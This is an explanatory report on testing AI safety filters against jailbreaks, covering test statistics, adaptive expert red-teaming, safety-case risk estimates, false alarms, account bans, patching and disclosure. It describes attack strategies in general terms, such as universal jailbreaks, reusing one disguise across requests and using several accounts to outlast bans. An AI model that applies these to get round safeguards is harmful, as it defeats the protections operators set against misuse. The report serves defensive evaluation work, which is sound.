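A static test is a good first screen because it costs little and can quickly reject a weak filter. Its statistical limits are easy to calculate. If a filter's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent harmful inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect score is

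p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.99%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as those tested.

The trials also have to be independent, and rewordings of one request usually aren't. Suppose the 300 inputs are 30 requests with ten versions each. If the filter always gives all ten versions the same verdict, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%. When the verdicts are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of inputs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per request and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 inputs are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the limit is roughly 5%.

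The leaderboard's results show how little a perfect score can rule out. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and called one universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
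|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

No successes in 1,000 draws means that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of draws would produce a universal jailbreak. But the collection contains 100 million possible attacks, so nearly 300,000 of them could still work. The result also sets no limit for attacks outside the collection, including all those that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues left out because of the cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

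Random search found the same weak points as the expert. Across the ten combinations of field and model for Grok and Gemini, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A low-effort screen like this can therefore show testers where to focus, although this evidence comes from only two models.

A static test can't replace an adaptive one. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a system of filters that reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to 0% on one set of harmful requests. An attack tailored to the system then succeeded on 71% of them, even though the filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests.

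### Repeated tries and correlated failures

If each variant of a request has an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 variants succeeds with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Real failures are correlated, which can change this figure a great deal. In all four cases below, the filter misses 2% of variants on average:

| How the misses are spread over requests | Chance of getting a random request through in 100 tries |
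|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% miss rate | 87% |
| Half have a 4% miss rate and half are never missed | 49% |
| One in five has a 10% miss rate and the rest are never missed | 20% |
| One in 50 always gets through and the rest never do | 2% |

The average miss rate can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to try many variants of each request and report how the misses are distributed. An attacker who can choose among several requests will pick the one the filter misses most often, so the last two cases may be less reassuring than they look.

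Correlation between successes can also help the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions, and any given disguise has a 2% chance of working on each one. If successes are independent, trying up to 100 disguises on each question, or 1,000 tries in total, gives a 24% chance of getting all ten answers. If instead each disguise works on all ten questions or on none, 100 tries on one question give an 87% chance of finding a disguise that works on all ten. Testers should therefore apply each promising disguise to the whole list of requests.

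These figures leave out anything the attacker learns from failures, which only a search can measure.

### Searching the whole system

An adaptive test should target the whole system, including the filters on requests and replies, the model, and the rules for suspending accounts. Some testers should get only the feedback an ordinary user gets. Others should also see the filter's scores and design documents, to help the operator estimate how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

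A test should use more than one automated attacker. In tests of AI agents, Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks with three attacking models combined as with the best one alone. Each attack should also do at least as well as sending the original request unchanged, which some published adaptive attacks failed to do.

Human experts need a reason to try hard to break the filter. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, and replacing those who do much worse than the others. The contractors should hold no shares in the developer, because a shareholder could profit from a favourable result. Clymer and colleagues also recommend a public bounty that pays only for successful attacks.

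The experts should know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker could, and have the same resources, including jailbreaks for sale online. They can reword a request, split it up or combine parts of several replies. In the main design, they can submit answers for grading as often as once every five minutes and see the score each time. A real beginner wouldn't have this help, so the test is likely to underestimate the effort a beginner needs.

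Each expert's result is a curve showing how many requests they had completed after each hour of work. This is more informative than a single success rate, because experts may reach the same final rate against a filter that takes two hours to bypass and one that takes 200.

### Turning hours of effort into risk

Clymer and colleagues use these curves in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes a British military standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use and setting. The main claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that expected harm from misuse stays below a stated limit. They estimate the harm per year as

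risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards lower p(t) by making the same progress take longer.

Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers and a person can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without a filter. If getting each answer past the filter takes an extra 0.4 days, the project takes 60 days. But if the person spends 12 days finding a universal jailbreak and then gets every answer without further delay, it takes 32 days. The risk estimate then depends on how many people would give up before day 32 or day 60, which experts have to guess.

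Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has highly uncertain parameters and that the approach is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. The same problem applies to lock-picking, because one good set of instructions gives the user everything they wanted. For a ban like that, the most important measure is how long it takes a user to get the first usable answer.

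### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges with a false alarm rate of 0.05%. In ten million exchanges, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 flags are correct, or 1.8%. Even catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise that share only to just under 2%. To make half the flags correct, the operator would need to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.0009%.

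The filter can still be useful despite the low share. Blocking 5,000 harmless exchanges out of ten million may be acceptable, but banning the users involved would not be. Measuring such a low false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. Even if the filter raises no false alarms, a tester needs about 6,000 independent harmless exchanges to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

### What account monitoring and patching change

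Flags can be much more informative when counted across a whole account. If false alarms were independent, an account with 100 harmless exchanges would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more flags, while an account with 100 plain requests for forbidden material would collect about 90. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, such as that of a locksmith who asks about locks every day. The operator therefore has to measure how often real, harmless accounts collect several flags.

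Monitoring limits how many attempts the filter has to withstand. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success and the operator closes an account after ten blocked requests. An attacker then has an 18% chance of success per account, compared with 87% over 100 attempts. But with five accounts, the chance rises to 64%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Monitoring also does little against someone who arrives with a jailbreak that already works, because the filter may never flag their requests.

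Clymer and colleagues test bans separately because experts who keep losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the operator tells the experts when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total time. A second team estimates how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

Rapid patching limits how long a successful attack stays useful. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. An expert with a universal jailbreak could complete the whole list of requests before the next update, but a real beginner might be able to use only three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the filters after every three completed requests. If jailbreaks are too rare to test patching properly, the developer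 can make variations of one jailbreak, give them to several experts and see how quickly the patches stop each version.

The simulation by Clymer and colleagues also covers the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took about three months to exceed the limit, so they allow the developer one month to fix the problem or restrict access. That deadline works only if causing harm takes a long time, and would be far too long if someone could do it with one afternoon's use of the jailbreak.

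Patches can also increase false alarms. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the reported bypass flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. After a patch, operators therefore need to measure false alarms again and run a new search for attacks. They should also retest after every model update, which can shift a probe's scores or let the model decode new disguises. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says that a mathematical proof extending Kurt Gödel's logic to AI supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

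### What to report

An average can hide a serious weakness. In the ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of contests overall but in 60% of contests in one scenario, where they succeeded against each of its two competitors in 7%. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% was wide, at 36% to 80%, but still narrow enough to identify the weakness. A report should therefore give the result for the worst request as well as the average, with the number of trials and a confidence interval for each. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that NIST has criticised common benchmark methods for failing to quantify uncertainty adequately.

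Readers also need to know how attackers' success rate rises with the hours, queries and money they spend. The false alarm rate should be reported at the same threshold used in the attack tests, because companies can otherwise report robustness at a strict threshold and false alarms at a loose one.

How a test judges success can change its conclusion. Timm and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if three automated graders all rated it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Compared with human labels for 600 replies, the graders counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful replies as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If they missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The graders probably miss fewer successes for the strongest attacks, since hundreds of attacks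 did reach 75%. Still, the leaderboard may undercount universal jailbreaks, especially in biology, where the graders missed 33% of successes.

The report should also include failed attacks, because without them nobody can tell whether the filter withstood a thorough search or a poor one. It should list the methods testers tried, the effort spent on each, and any that bypassed the filter but produced a useless answer. It should also give the test date and the exact version of the system, since Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it.

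Test reports currently vary widely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind documented tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities, and found that each report included useful details that the other two lacked.

A list of successful attacks should also rate the severity of each one. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Severity is separate from whether the filter recognised the request, so a jailbreak that reveals only what any public tool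 can find scores zero on Anthropic's scale even if the filter completely failed to recognise the request.

### Where published guidance disagrees

UK AISI's principles set out a process and let the developer choose the requirement. The developer states the requirement, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. UK AISI recommends that outside experts gather some of the evidence or review it. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues follows these steps and adds a numerical limit on risk.

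MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a more standardised test. It first grades a system on ordinary hazardous prompts, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures how much the system's performance falls. It calls this drop the Resilience Gap. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack. The benchmark is still a draft, and *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results without naming the systems, so customers can't use them to choose one.

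FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which accompanies the leaderboard, requires that no known or easily found version of its listed jailbreaks works reliably.

| Guidance | Main evidence | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Expert attacks, fixed test sets and automated attacks | The safeguards meet the developer's stated requirement |
| Clymer and colleagues | Hours that paid experts need to complete harmful requests | Estimated harm stays below a stated limit |
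| MLCommons | The same grading before and during known attacks | A high grade that falls little under attack |
| Timm and colleagues | Combinations of fixed attacks | No listed attack works reliably |

The Resilience Gap can be misleading on its own. A system that responds safely to 70% of ordinary hazardous prompts and 65% under attack has a gap of 5 points. One that scores 99% and 90% has a gap of 9 points, although it is safer in both conditions. A filter that blocks everything has no gap, even though it also blocks every harmless request. FAR.AI's leaderboard can't measure false alarms either, because both of its sets of requests are harmful. The GovAI report recommends that companies publish false alarm rates on harmless prompts.

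A deeper disagreement is whether to judge a safeguard by its resistance to known attacks or by the effort needed to find new ones. MLCommons and FAR.AI use fixed attacks, which make comparisons between companies cheaper and fairer. Clymer and colleagues rely on people who keep searching for new attacks, which is closer to the actual threat but costs more and depends on whom the developer hires. The two approaches work well in sequence, starting with the fixed test, because failing it is good evidence that a filter is weak. If the filter passes, paying for a search is justified.

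NIST's recent drafts don't settle the disagreement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) defines terms for attacks and defences as a basis for later standards. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating how much AI helps people carry out tasks. These practices could improve the estimates a safety case needs.

### Sharing results without helping attackers

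Other researchers can't check a test without knowing which attacks the testers used, but publishing working attacks helps people misuse the system. Publication can also make the test less useful, because companies quickly patch the exact wording of well-known attacks. Timm and colleagues therefore adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them. FAR.AI kept some attacks secret. techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and didn't intend its tests to certify systems as safe or unsafe.

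Secrecy can also protect a company from criticism. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to sign restrictive confidentiality agreements. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria outsiders can't see. Other developers may offer no suitable way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

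Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them consistently, notify every affected company and give them a limited time to fix the flaws. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms without publishing full prompts or harmful answers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in such arrangements. But the proposal follows the example of computer security, where a coordination centre has handled software vulnerabilities in this way since 1988.

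A public report on a filter test could include the claim being tested, the types of disguise, the budget, the scoring rules, all the success and failure rates, and the dates of any repairs. An independent reviewer could hold the exact prompts, then rerun them and search for new ones after each update. Anthropic's reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 already allows some of this openness. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.
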